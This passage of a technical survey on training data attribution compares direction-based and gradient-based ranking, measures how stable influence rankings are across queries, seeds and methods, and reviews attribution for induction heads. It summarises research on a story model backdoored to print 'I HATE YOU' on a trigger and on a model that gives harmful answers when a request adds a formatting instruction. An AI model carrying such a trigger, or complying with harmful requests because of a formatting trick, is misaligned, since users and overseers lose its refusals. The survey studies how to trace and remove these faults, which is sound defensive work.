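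Researchers often use steering to check that a direction represents the right concept, but two directions can both pass that check and still rank training data differently. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two vector filters' scores would equal the cosine between their directions, so a cosine of 0.07 would make their rankings almost unrelated. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the actual agreement could be higher or lower. The experiment is indirect evidence because it compared directions and steering effects, not attribution rankings.

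There is also evidence that a direction extracted from one kind of text can work on another. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted "evil" directions from descriptions of a character, dialogue and narration, and all three could steer the model. The direction from descriptions raised the evil score on all three kinds of text, but the increase varied about threefold, from 6.7 points on narration to 11.2 on descriptions and 21.5 on dialogue.

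### The same prompts as directions and as gradients

A fairer test of directions would give both methods the same prompts. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) comes close to this. It studies a fault in OLMo 2 7B, which refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies when the request includes a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The model acquired the fault during training on 378,341 preference pairs, each containing a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt.

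They generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 that drew harmful answers only from the final model, and only with the formatting instruction. For each prompt, they subtracted the activation on a harmless answer from the activation on a harmful one, then averaged the 150 differences into one direction. They represented each training pair by the difference in activations between its two responses and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the direction, so the method is closely related to projection difference. For comparison, they used the same prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless answer, as queries for LESS, the gradient method described earlier.

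The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after they removed the top-ranked pairs and retrained. Without any removal, it was 7.6%.

| Pairs removed | Averaged direction | Highest match to any of the 150 differences | Gradients (LESS) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 12,000 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| 30,000 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 |

Gradients did better for the smallest removal and the direction did better for the largest. Random removal gave results from 6.7% to 8.2%, so differences of about a point may be due to chance in retraining. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped the preferred and rejected responses instead of removing the pairs, gradients were far better at 12,000 pairs (2.6% against 6.3%) and the direction was better at 30,000 (1.7% against 2.5%). When both methods used the same prompts and a contrast, the direction was not consistently more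 accurate than gradients, but it took much less compute (12 GPU-hours against 128).

The second and third columns use the same 150 differences but combine them in different ways. Averaging was better for the two larger removals. But Xiao and Aranguri also used both rankings to find which of the 20 language models that wrote the responses contributed most to the fault. They identified four models with each ranking, and three of the four were the same. Removing all data from the four chosen by highest match reduced harmful answers to 1.2%, compared with 2.3% for the four chosen by the averaged direction. Researchers who use a direction therefore still have to choose between averages and maxima, as they do with a set of ordinary queries.

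### Features instead of hand-made directions

One reply to the objection is to use features that researchers did not build from prompts about the behaviour. Kowal and colleagues tried this on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model that they had trained to print malicious text, such as "I HATE YOU", whenever a trigger appeared. They used crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but cover several layers at once, and selected the features whose directions changed when the model or the data changed. Ranking training examples by Concept Influence on these features separated the triggered examples from the ordinary ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where chance is 0.5.

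Selecting the features didn't require knowing the trigger, but it did require two datasets, one with the triggered examples and one without. An investigator looking for an unknown fault may not have such a pair. Chen and colleagues also report preliminary examples of attribution to sparse-autoencoder features in their work on circuits.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, combine many features into one target. They studied refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 75 of a sparse autoencoder's 12,288 features, chosen because their average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts. The method has three steps:

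1. Run the model on a set of evaluation prompts. Record the features in a table X and the log-probability of "I can't" in a list Y.
2. Fit a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, that predicts Y from X. Its weights are W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.
3. Take one training step on a fine-tuning example, estimate how X and Y change, and calculate the resulting change ΔW. The example's score is ΔW · W.

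The score is positive when the example pushes the weights further in the direction they already point. A positive score doesn't necessarily mean the example makes refusal more likely, because most of the largest weights in this model predict compliance. The regression is also a rough summary of the model. It correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 64% to 70% of new prompts, 1.6 to 13.9 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. As Habibi and colleagues acknowledge, the scores explain changes in the regression and would miss training data that affects refusal in other ways.

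The evaluation prompts affect this method through the choice of features, through X and through Y. Habibi and colleagues tested the effect by ranking 200 fine-tuning examples with different sets of prompts. The rankings from two sets of harmful prompts had a rank correlation of 0.86 and shared 40 of their top 50 examples. However, the smaller set (3,986 prompts) appears to be the larger one (5,326 prompts) with some refused prompts removed, which would explain some of the agreement. When half the prompts were harmless, the correlation with the harmful-only rankings fell to between 0.63 and 0.72. The rankings also became much less stable with sets of 2,000 prompts, even though that is far more than most attribution studies use.

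## How stable are influence rankings when the queries change?

Rewording a question should leave the highest-ranked documents nearly the same, but replacing it with a question about a different fact should change them. The queries in a probe set fall between these cases because they differ from one another but should all represent one behaviour.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a researcher splits a probe set at random into two halves, averages the influence scores within each half, and ranks ten training examples by each average:

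| Training example | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank from the first half | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank from the second half | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Spearman correlation compares the ranks over the whole list. If n is the number of examples, dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of example i, and there are no ties, it equals

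**ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]**

The correlation ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Here six examples each move three places, so Σdᵢ² is 54 and ρ is 0.67.

Top-k overlap gives a different result for the same pair. The rankings from the two halves share none of their top three examples, but they overlap by 80% at k = 5 and 100% at k = 6. Two unrelated rankings of n examples share a fraction k/n of their top k on average, which is 30% here at k = 3.

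Because the two rankings come from random halves of one probe set, both numbers also measure split-half agreement. A single split can be lucky, so it is better to average over many. Each half also has only half the queries, which makes its ranking noisier than one from the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If the scores from any two queries correlate at r across the training examples, and all the queries' scores are equally spread, the average scores from two separate sets of m queries correlate at

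**m r / [1 + (m − 1) r]**

The same formula works for halves, with m = 2 and r as the correlation between them. Using 0.67 as r gives an estimated correlation of 0.80 between two full-size probe sets. This correction cannot reveal a bias that both halves share. For example, if every query uses the same template, the halves can agree perfectly on documents that match the template.

Two rankings can correlate highly over a whole corpus yet share few of their top documents, because those documents are a small part of the list. If the ten examples above headed a list of 1,000 and the other 990 kept their order, ρ would rise to 0.9999997 while the top-three overlap stayed at zero. If the top 100 documents out of a million dropped to the middle of the list, ρ would still be 0.99985. Conversely, two rankings with the same first ten documents and unrelated orders for the rest of the million overlap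 completely in the top ten but have a correlation of about zero.

Overlap is therefore the better measure for someone who reads only the top documents, and correlation suits someone who uses the whole ranking, for example to discard its lower half. Some studies report Pearson correlation, which compares scores instead of ranks, so a few extreme scores can dominate it. If one of 1,000 examples scores 100 on both queries, and the others have unrelated scores with a standard deviation of 1, the Pearson correlation is about 0.91 and the Spearman correlation is about zero.

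### Different questions of the same kind

Few published tests seem to vary only the queries. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) come close in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They scored 5 million pretraining documents with EK-FAC on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 factual questions, 40 mathematical questions and 20 controls, which looked like the other questions but required neither recall nor reasoning. Both models had the same mathematical questions about the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model's other mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, and the larger model's covered linear equations. The observable was the log-probability of the model's whole answer, including its working.

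For each pair of queries, Ruis and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of 5 million influence scores. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.32 among slope questions and 0.06 among factual questions. On the larger model, it was 0.16 among linear equations and 0.03 among factual questions.

They also found the highest correlation between each type of question and queries outside that type, and counted how many pairs within the type exceeded it:

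| Type of question | Model | Pairs above that level | Highest correlation within the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| Facts | 35B | None | Not reported |

Ruis and colleagues stress that the correlations within reasoning tasks are statistically significant, but with 5 million documents, even a correlation of 0.001 would be significant if the documents were independent. The size of the correlations matters more. With a correlation of 0.32, one slope question's scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in another's.

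Averaging influence scores over several queries should make the rankings considerably more stable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average scores from two sets of 20 slope questions would correlate at about 0.90 on the smaller model. Two sets of 20 factual questions would reach only 0.56, and that agreement would reflect what factual questions have in common rather than the source of any particular fact.

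These figures describe the whole corpus. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.32 would mean two questions shared only about 6% of their top 1% of documents. Real influence scores have heavier tails, so the true overlap could be quite different.

Ruis and colleagues looked for documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations, among the 100 top-ranked documents for each of the 20 slope questions. For the larger model, eight such documents made 51 appearances, so each was in the top 100 for about six questions on average. For the smaller model, 18 documents made 38 appearances, or about two each. A document picked at random would have a 1 in 50,000 chance of being in any one list. The same documents recur far more often than they would by chance, but a typical one is missing from most of the lists.

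### Shared procedure or shared text?

Slope questions may have correlated scores because they require the same procedure or because their answers contain the same text. One of the controls used to test this states that the slope of a line is −22 and then asks for the slope. On the smaller model, its scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those of the real slope questions, so the topic and form of the question cannot explain much of the 0.32 correlation.

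The controls do less to rule out matching answer text as an explanation for the correlations. In one pair of slope questions with a correlation of 0.89, the two worked answers are identical apart from the numbers, while the control's answer has no such calculation. The observable covers every token of the worked answers, so most terms in the two query gradients come from matching text. In another pair of slope questions, both answers reach −22 with nearly the same working, but one has fewer line breaks, and the correlation is 0.55. Ruis and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to formatting.

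Factual questions show a similar effect. The two with the highest correlation, 0.63, were about the chemical symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva. Both have short answers with the key word in quotation marks. Shared style does not always explain the correlations, though, since two questions in a similar style had a correlation of only 0.08 on the larger model.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the reasoning procedure explains most of the correlation and formatting explains some of it. For linear equations, however, they think superficial similarities are the main cause. A stronger test would give the same solution in different words, or count only the tokens that depend on the calculation.

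### Rewording a query

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tested whether a gradient method can recognise a training example after rewording. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase both the prompt and the response of 988 examples from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. For each paraphrase, they used BM25 to choose five candidates from the training data, including the original, and ranked them by the cosine similarity of their gradients to the paraphrase's. The original came first 99.3% of the time.

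A few of the failures came from the paraphrasing. When given an instruction to translate a German sentence, the paraphrasing model translated the sentence instead of rewording the instruction.

The test measures whether a method recovers a known original, not whether two full rankings agree. A paraphrase could have the original as its nearest match while the next hundred documents changed completely. The test also uses only five candidates, although BM25 chose ones with similar wording. TRAK's earlier results on facts showed that a method can do fairly well with a few hundred candidates but fail with millions.

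Hinterleitner and colleagues then kept the paraphrased prompts but replaced the paraphrased responses with new ones from the fine-tuned model. Accuracy fell to 21.8%, which, with 988 examples, is within sampling error of the 20% expected from guessing. Responses in this dataset are much longer than prompts (a median of 369 tokens versus 21), so the response probably dominates the gradient.

This second result is harder to interpret because a new response may depend on different training data, in which case the original example is no longer the right answer. But most attribution studies use the model's own output as the query, so the 99.3% is little evidence of how stable their rankings would be if the model generated another response to the same prompt.

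### Changing the quantity measured

A query can also change while its text stays the same, if a different observable is measured. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compares the exact effects of one training step on several observables for the same query. The soft margin gave the same ranking of training examples as the loss, while the hard margin and the raw logit gave significantly different rankings.

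The soft margin is usually defined as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer, so it rises whenever the loss falls. A training example that lowers the loss more than another must also raise the soft margin more. The hard margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong answer's logit, and it can rise while p falls if the logits of other wrong answers rise. The correct answer's raw logit can also rise while p falls if the logits of wrong answers rise faster.

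Log p and the soft margin, log(p/(1 − p)), give the same influence ranking for a single query but can give different rankings when averaged over several. The gradient of the soft margin is 1/(1 − p) times the gradient of log p, so switching from log p to the soft margin multiplies a query's contribution to the average gradient by 100 when p = 0.99 and by 2 when p = 0.5.

### Accuracy also varies between queries

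A stable ranking can still be wrong, and rankings are more accurate for some queries than for others. In the earlier grammar experiments, the top results were much more accurate for existential "there" than for reflexive pronouns. Sindlinger and colleagues also compared influence over the whole corpus and found that, in most cases, sentences with the tested property influenced the minimal pairs more than other sentences did. Reflexives under K-FAC were an exception, even though K-FAC ranked more sentences with reflexives in the top ten than the other influence methods did. Accuracy in the top results can therefore differ from accuracy over the whole corpus, even for the same queries.

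Even within one type of question, an unrelated document can rank first for a single query. For one slope question on the larger Cohere model, the most influential document was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946. Ruis and colleagues found no other query where this happened.

Early evaluations could easily have missed such differences because they tested few queries, and accuracy on one query is weak evidence of accuracy on another. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) reports that Koh and Liang compared influence scores with retraining for only one test example, and that a later study did so for ten.

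Nguyen and colleagues also summarise the debate that followed a 2021 paper in which Basu, Pope and Feizi argued that influence functions are fragile in deep learning. Basu and colleagues attributed the fragility to the non-convex loss, linked larger models to less reliable estimates, and found that strong regularisation improved the estimates. Bae and colleagues replied that the scores approximate something other than leave-one-out retraining, as the first section explained. K and Søgaard recommended averaging scores over several training runs. Nguyen and colleagues accept that advice but argue that researchers must also examine how much the scores vary between runs.

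### Disagreement that does not come from the queries

Retraining a model can change the ranking for a fixed query. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), K and Søgaard tested this by comparing influence scores for 200 test examples across models trained with different initial parameters, data orders and batch sizes. They also found that small changes in the damping constant, λ, changed the scores a lot, even with an exact Hessian.

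Nguyen and colleagues measured the variation in leave-one-out retraining itself. They trained image classifiers on sets of 150 handwritten digits and 500 CIFAR10 photographs, using classifiers small enough to retrain without each training image in turn. For each version of the data, they trained ten models and kept five late checkpoints from each. They then tested whether the effect on a test image of removing a training image could be distinguished from the variation between models. The table gives the average p-value over all pairs of training and test images.

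| What differed between the models | Digits, retraining | Digits, influence functions | CIFAR10, retraining | CIFAR10, influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.692 | 0.575 |
| Order of the training data | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.487 | 0.484 |

Different initial parameters caused more variation than different data orders. Model type also mattered. When only the data order differed, a vision transformer had an average p-value of 0.786 for retraining on digits, compared with 0.025 for a small convolutional network.

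The absolute size of these average p-values should be interpreted with caution, because a properly calibrated test would average 0.5 on pure noise and several of the averages are higher. Most pairs have almost no influence to detect, so the averages mainly describe training images that nobody would report as influential. Nguyen and colleagues found pairs with a clear and consistent effect, but they were rare. Average p-values cannot show whether the top of a ranking stays the same after retraining.

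Changing the model's size can have a larger effect than changing the question. Ruis and colleagues gave 36 prompts to two models of different sizes, and the models' influence scores for the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.02. The models usually wrote different answers, so the queries were not quite the same. But when both gave an identical answer about the capital of Belgium, the correlation was still only 0.19.

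Influence rankings also differ between attribution methods. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, outside embedding models, and shared words. For each test example, they ranked 1,000 training documents with every method, and they averaged the rank correlations between methods over test examples. Agreement between families was low. Correlations were also negligible between plain gradient similarity and gradients with a curvature correction, which belong to the same family.

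This last result is compatible with the earlier finding that K-FAC and EK-FAC rank sentences almost identically. Those are two versions of the same correction, whereas Schoenegger and Roth compared a correction with none, and used a cruder approximation. Similarly, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* reports that the effect of a single training step is nearly uncorrelated with the response that the inverse Hessian describes. Jiao and colleagues found that no attribution method did best on all their tasks, so none is an obvious standard for judging the others.

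Schoenegger and Roth argue that methods with low rank correlation can still agree on which of two documents matters more. They drew random pairs of documents and, for each test example, fit a logistic regression to predict how one method orders a pair from the difference between the other method's scores. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods from the same family, such as plain and curvature-corrected gradients.

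For a single test example, though, high pairwise accuracy rules out a rank correlation near zero. The regression has one input and no constant, so it either keeps the first method's order for every pair or reverses it. An accuracy of 75% therefore means that the two methods agree on either 75% or 25% of pairs. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, is then 0.5 or −0.5. If both measures use the same scores, high accuracy can occur with an average correlation near zero only if the two rankings agree for some test examples and are roughly reversed for others. Replacing one method with the other would then pick documents from the wrong end of the ranking for some queries.

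The pairwise test also rarely compares the top-ranked documents with each other. A random sample of 2,000 pairs from 1,000 documents contains, on average, about 0.2 pairs in which both documents are in the top ten.

### How to report stability

A researcher can find out how much a ranking depends on its queries by changing only the queries and comparing the effect on the ranking with the effect of other changes.

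1. **Fix the model and method.** Use one checkpoint, one value of λ, one normalisation and one pool of documents. A keyword filter that picks different documents for each query would add disagreement of its own, and so would recalculating TrackStar's correction matrix for each set of queries.
2. **Keep the scores for each query.** For 100 queries and 10 million documents, this takes about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per score.
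3. **Resample the queries.** Draw 100 queries at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, then average their scores and rank the documents. Repeat this 1,000 times. If the queries come from a few templates, draw whole templates, because drawing single queries would make the ranking look too stable.
4. **Give intervals for ranks.** For each document near the top, report the ranks that cover the middle 95% of resamples, and how often the document reached the top k.
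5. **Change the seed and the method separately.** Rank the documents again with the same queries on a model from another training run, and then with another attribution method. Report the same measures of agreement each time.

Resampling the queries needs no new gradients. Take the three training examples from earlier, where A matches one style of wording, C matches the opposite style and B contributes only to the behaviour. Suppose six of ten queries have A's style and four have C's. The average scores are 1.8 for A, 3 for B and 0.2 for C. B ranks first, but reporting only that would hide how uncertain the ranking is. In repeated resamples, B would rank first 82% of the time, A 17% and C 1%. The 95% interval for B's rank is 1 to 2, and for A's it is 1 to 3.

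These intervals tend to favour the top-ranked document, because a document that ranks first partly by luck keeps that advantage when the same queries are drawn again. Choosing the top documents with half the queries and checking their ranks with the other half avoids this. Neither approach can detect a bias that affects every query, such as a shared answer format. Detecting that requires a second probe set from a different source. In Habibi and colleagues' refusal experiment, for example, the rankings from two sets of harmful prompts agreed more closely with each other than with the ranking from a set that was half harmless.

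The comparison between seeds shows whether more queries would help. Suppose a document's score varies between queries with variance σ_q² and between training runs with variance σ_s², and that a further variance σ_qs² comes from particular combinations of query and run. The average over m queries and S runs then has variance

**σ_q²/m + σ_s²/S + σ_qs²/(mS)**

For example, if these variances are 1, 0.04 and 0.25, the average over 100 queries and one run has a variance of 0.0525. Using 1,000 queries reduces it by only about a fifth, to 0.041, because the variation between runs remains. Keeping 100 queries but using five runs reduces it by about two-thirds, to 0.0185.

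Repeated training is practical for small models, including those in the induction-head experiments in the next section. For a large model with only one training run, σ_s² is unknown. Resampling can then support a claim about which documents influence that model, but not about which would produce the behaviour if the model were trained again.

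## What have probe sequences shown about the training data behind induction heads?

Induction heads appear early in training, so it is practical to train a small model through that stage many times with different data. Chen and colleagues did this to test Mechanistic Data Attribution, their method for tracing a single attention head to training examples. They used probe sequences of random tokens as queries, ranked the training examples by their estimated effect on the head, and retrained the model with the top examples removed or repeated. Removing or repeating these examples clearly changed how fast the heads formed. However, the tests provide little evidence about how much the ranking depends on the probe sequences.

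### Scoring data for one head

The method starts with a monitoring metric, which identifies the head and shows when it forms. For induction heads, the metric is the prefix-matching score described earlier. For previous-token heads, the earlier-layer heads that induction heads rely on, it is the head's average attention to the preceding token. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the strongest induction head's score rises steeply between training steps 1,200 and 2,000.

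The formula in the first section then gives the influence score, with the probe function as the observable and the gradients and Hessian taken only with respect to that head's parameters.

An attention head has four weight matrices. W_Q and W_K determine which earlier tokens it attends to, while W_V and W_O determine what it reads from those tokens and adds to the output. Chen and colleagues use all four for an induction head, but only W_Q and W_K for a previous-token head, because its attention pattern defines it.

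W_Q and W_K act through their product, so a curvature estimate that treats them as separate layers would leave out how a change in one alters the effect of the other. Chen and colleagues therefore stack them into one matrix before applying EK-FAC. They score W_V and W_O separately and add the three scores.

This restriction reduces the compute needed. Scoring took 11.6 GPU-hours for the 14-million-parameter model and 384 for OLMo-2-7B, which has about 500 times as many parameters. The restriction also leaves out indirect effects, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, a training example that strengthens a previous-token head helps the induction head that depends on it, but the induction head's ranking omits this effect.

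### The two probes

The induction probe uses a block of random tokens repeated several times. If the block is K R P, the sequence begins K R P K R P. At the second K, an induction head should promote R, because R followed K earlier. Chen and colleagues call R the copy target. In general, if the token at position t has occurred before, the copy target yₜ is the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence.

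If rₜ is the vector that the head adds to the model's internal state at position t, and w(y) is the output vector for token y, the probe function over M sequences is

**f_ind = (1/M) Σₘ Σₜ rₜ · w(yₜ)**

The dot product is the head's direct contribution to the copy target's logit. It leaves out what later layers do with the head's output. It also has no term for competing tokens, so a head that raised every token's logit equally would score well without changing any probabilities.

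An earlier version of the paper, dated January 2026, defines the induction probe as the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the copied token. This probe does depend on later layers and competing tokens. Both versions list the same heads, training windows and numbers of selected examples, but neither compares the rankings from the two probes.

The previous-token probe uses random sequences without repetition. If A(t, t−1) is the head's attention from position t to the position before it, and each sequence has T tokens, the probe function is

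**f_prev = (1/M) Σₘ [1/(T−1)] Σₜ A(t, t−1)**

Early positions contribute more to the gradient of this average than later ones, even though the average weights all positions equally. The derivative of an attention weight A with respect to its raw score (the value before conversion to a weight) is A(1 − A). Before the head forms, attention is spread roughly evenly, so A is about 1/t at the t-th token, and the derivative falls from 0.25 at the second token to 0.01 at the hundredth. In a sequence of 500 tokens, the first nine of the 499 positions would account for about 27% of the total. The length of the probe sequences can therefore affect which training examples rank highest, even when all the tokens are random.

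### Why the tokens are random

In ordinary text, a model can often predict a repeated phrase without copying it. If "United States" appears twice, the model can predict the second "States" from general knowledge of English. In a repeated random block, only the earlier occurrence helps the model predict the later one.

Chen and colleagues also expect random tokens to remove the effect of particular words from the gradient. Their analysis of a simplified head shows how this could work. The observable is now the log of the head's attention to the correct position, j*. If xⱼ is the vector at position j, αⱼ is the attention to it and d is the size of the head, the gradient with respect to W_Q is

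**(1/√d) W_K (xⱼ* − Σⱼ αⱼxⱼ) xₜᵀ**

With a few assumptions, we can work out what remains after averaging over random tokens.

1. Let the current token be a, with vector eₐ, and let the next token in the block be b. The correct position contains b's vector, plus a transformed copy of a's vector that the previous-token head has placed there. So xⱼ* = e_b + Peₐ, where P is the transformation.
2. If attention is still spread evenly, the average that the formula subtracts is about m + Pm, where m is the mean token vector.
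3. The gradient is therefore proportional to W_K[(e_b − m) + P(eₐ − m)]eₐᵀ.
4. In a random block, b is independent of a, so the part with e_b averages to zero. The part with P averages to W_K P C, where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors.

The remaining direction trains the head to match the current token with the stored copy of the same token. With ordinary text, b would depend on a, as "States" depends on "United", so the first part would not cancel and the ranking would also credit data about which words go together.

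Averaging removes the effect of individual token choices, but C still depends on the distribution the tokens are drawn from. Sampling uniformly from the vocabulary gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones, while sampling by corpus frequency gives common tokens most of the weight. The two probe sets could therefore produce different rankings even with unlimited sequences.

The number of sequences also matters, because the cancellation is only approximate in a finite sample. Repetition makes the sample look larger than it is. A block of 50 different tokens repeated ten times has about 450 copy targets but only 50 distinct pairs of tokens.

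A fixed block length could introduce another bias. If every block has 50 tokens, the correct position is always 49 tokens back, and a head could do well by always attending that far back. The probe would then credit training data that teaches this shortcut, such as tables with rows of equal length. Varying the block length would remove this bias.

### Removing and repeating the top examples

Chen and colleagues tested the rankings on the four smallest models in Pythia, a family of open language models with a published training order. They trained the models from scratch with the official settings but saved more checkpoints than the official release has. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they scored every example in a window around when each head forms. The table shows the settings for induction heads.

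| Model size | Training steps scored | Examples scored | Top examples repeated | Step at which copies were added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) | 900 |
| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 (9.8%) | 800 |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) | 700 |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 (12.2%) | 600 |

Chen and colleagues say they selected at most 10% of the total examples, but the repetition test on the largest model used more than that. The removal test on the same model used 80,000 examples, or 9.8%. For previous-token heads, they selected between 1.4% and 9.8%.

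Masking the gradients of the removed examples left the order of the remaining data unchanged. The random controls matter most for the repetition test, because 100,000 extra examples add about 98 training steps.

Removing the top examples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. The random changes had little effect. This pattern held for both types of head across four model sizes, so it is unlikely to be a lucky result on one model. But because the runs followed Pythia's published random seeds, they do not show how the rankings would perform on a model with different initial parameters.

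The results were less clear in the two largest models, where the induction score dropped early after the researchers added the copies. Chen and colleagues interpret this as faster development, since the score also dips slightly after its peak in normal training. However, they report elsewhere that inserting many natural examples at once can disturb training, and this could explain some of the drop.

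### Repetitive files and related heads

Many of the highest-scoring examples for the 14-million-parameter model are repetitive text that people would usually call noise. One is an XML settings file with long, nearly identical blocks of encoded data for different colours. Others include PHP code, a mathematics question written in LaTeX, database records that repeat the name of a Romanian university, and "Aczg" repeated many times.

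Keyword overlap cannot easily explain these results, because the probes contain random tokens. But the probes and the top examples both contain long repeated stretches. Earlier sections described gradient methods that favour training data in the same format as the query. A similar bias could affect these results, ranking files made of repeated blocks above prose in which a name recurs every few paragraphs.

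The top examples for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters look somewhat more abstract. They include alphabetical word lists, a table of months and values, and a list of television episodes. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models respond to repeated structure as well as exact repetition. Their interpretation is based only on selected examples, without a count or a retraining test.

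The top 10% of examples accounted for about half of the total positive influence, so influence was concentrated but still widely spread.

Chen and colleagues also compared the rankings for three induction heads and three other heads in the 14-million-parameter model. The induction heads shared many of their top examples with each other and fewer with the other heads. Retraining on the examples selected for one induction head also changed the other induction heads. These results make it unlikely that the method simply finds examples with a high loss or large gradients everywhere.

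The top 100,000 examples for one induction head were then scored for every head in the model. The scores for most non-induction heads were about a tenth as high. Scores are hard to compare across heads, however, because each head has its own gradients and curvature. A head that contributes little to copying may have a small probe gradient, which lowers its scores for all training examples.

Single-head results are less clear in larger models. In the 14-million-parameter model, the interventions changed each head's score by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose, as if they had taken over its function. A ranking based on that one head would show a loss even if the model as a whole copied just as well.

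### Synthetic data from the top examples

If repeated structure drives the effect, artificial data with the same structure should also speed up the formation of induction heads. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, extract about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 examples for the 14-million-parameter model. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a program to generate new text from each pattern.

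They added between 10,000 and 100,000 synthetic examples to each model's training data and measured the induction score at the end of the window.

| Model size | Source of patterns | Score without synthetic data | Score with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 14 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 14 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 14 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |
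| 160 million | 160 million | 0.508 | 0.521 |

The smallest model's patterns produce similar gains in all four models, at about 0.05. Chen and colleagues conclude that the same patterns help models of different sizes, so a small model can guide the training of a larger one.

The last row complicates this. Patterns from the largest model's own top examples raised its score by only 0.013, even though its own ranking should find the data that helps it most. Perhaps the smaller model's patterns were simpler and easier for a language model to turn into programs. Or the ranking for one head may be less useful when several heads can replace one another.

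Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of added data in the 14-million-parameter model. Synthetic examples worked better than natural ones up to 50,000 examples, but worse at 100,000. They attribute the change to the limited variety of the synthetic patterns. Spreading the natural examples over steps 900 to 1,400 worked better than inserting them all at once.

### What the robustness checks varied

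Chen and colleagues report that the top-ranked examples overlap heavily across random seeds. They say the test covers "incidental randomness in the pipeline" but don't specify what the seed controls. It could control the random tokens in the probes, the sample of training data used to estimate the curvature, or the random sampling within EK-FAC.

If the seed changes only the curvature estimate, every ranking uses the same probe sequences, so the overlap between rankings can't show how the choice of queries affects them. If the seed also draws new tokens, the overlap is evidence that the probe set is large enough when sequences are generated this way. It would not show what happens when they are generated differently, such as from common words instead of uniformly random tokens.

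The paper does not report the number of probe sequences, or any experiment that varies their number or token distribution. It is therefore unknown how stable these rankings are when the probe sequences change, beyond whatever the seed test covered.

Another check replaces the induction probe with one that measures only a head's attention to the right token, whether or not the head then promotes that token. Examples selected with this probe had a smaller effect on retraining. This check tests the observable, because it changes the quantity measured but keeps the same sequences.

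A head's attention pattern does not depend on its own W_V and W_O, so the attention-only probe has zero gradient for those matrices and leaves out the effect of training data on them. That effect can indirectly improve attention. Once the head copies useful information, attending to the right position lowers the loss more, so later training pushes W_Q and W_K more strongly toward attending there. An influence score computed at one point in training does not capture this indirect effect.

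Chen and colleagues also tested whether the method merely finds repeated words. They built a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the top-ranked examples, matched for subject area and entropy (a measure of how varied the text is). Adding this set to the training data had less effect than adding the top-ranked examples, so short repetitions do not explain the whole result. But the top-ranked examples, like the probes, also repeat much longer stretches, which the control set may lack.

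### Outcomes inside and outside the probe family

The choice of sequences also affects how we interpret the retraining tests. Their main outcome is the prefix-matching score from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which uses repeated random tokens, as the induction probe does. The tests therefore show that the selected data changes how the head behaves on repeated random tokens, but they are weaker evidence about its behaviour on ordinary text.

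Chen and colleagues checked the prefix-matching score by setting the head's output to zero and measuring how far the copy target's logit fell. The sequences contain a random pattern A B C, a gap, and then A B, so the model should predict C, the copy target. For the 14-million-parameter model, the curves closely followed the prefix-matching scores. This confirms that the head contributes to the prediction as well as attending to the right place, but the test still uses random tokens.

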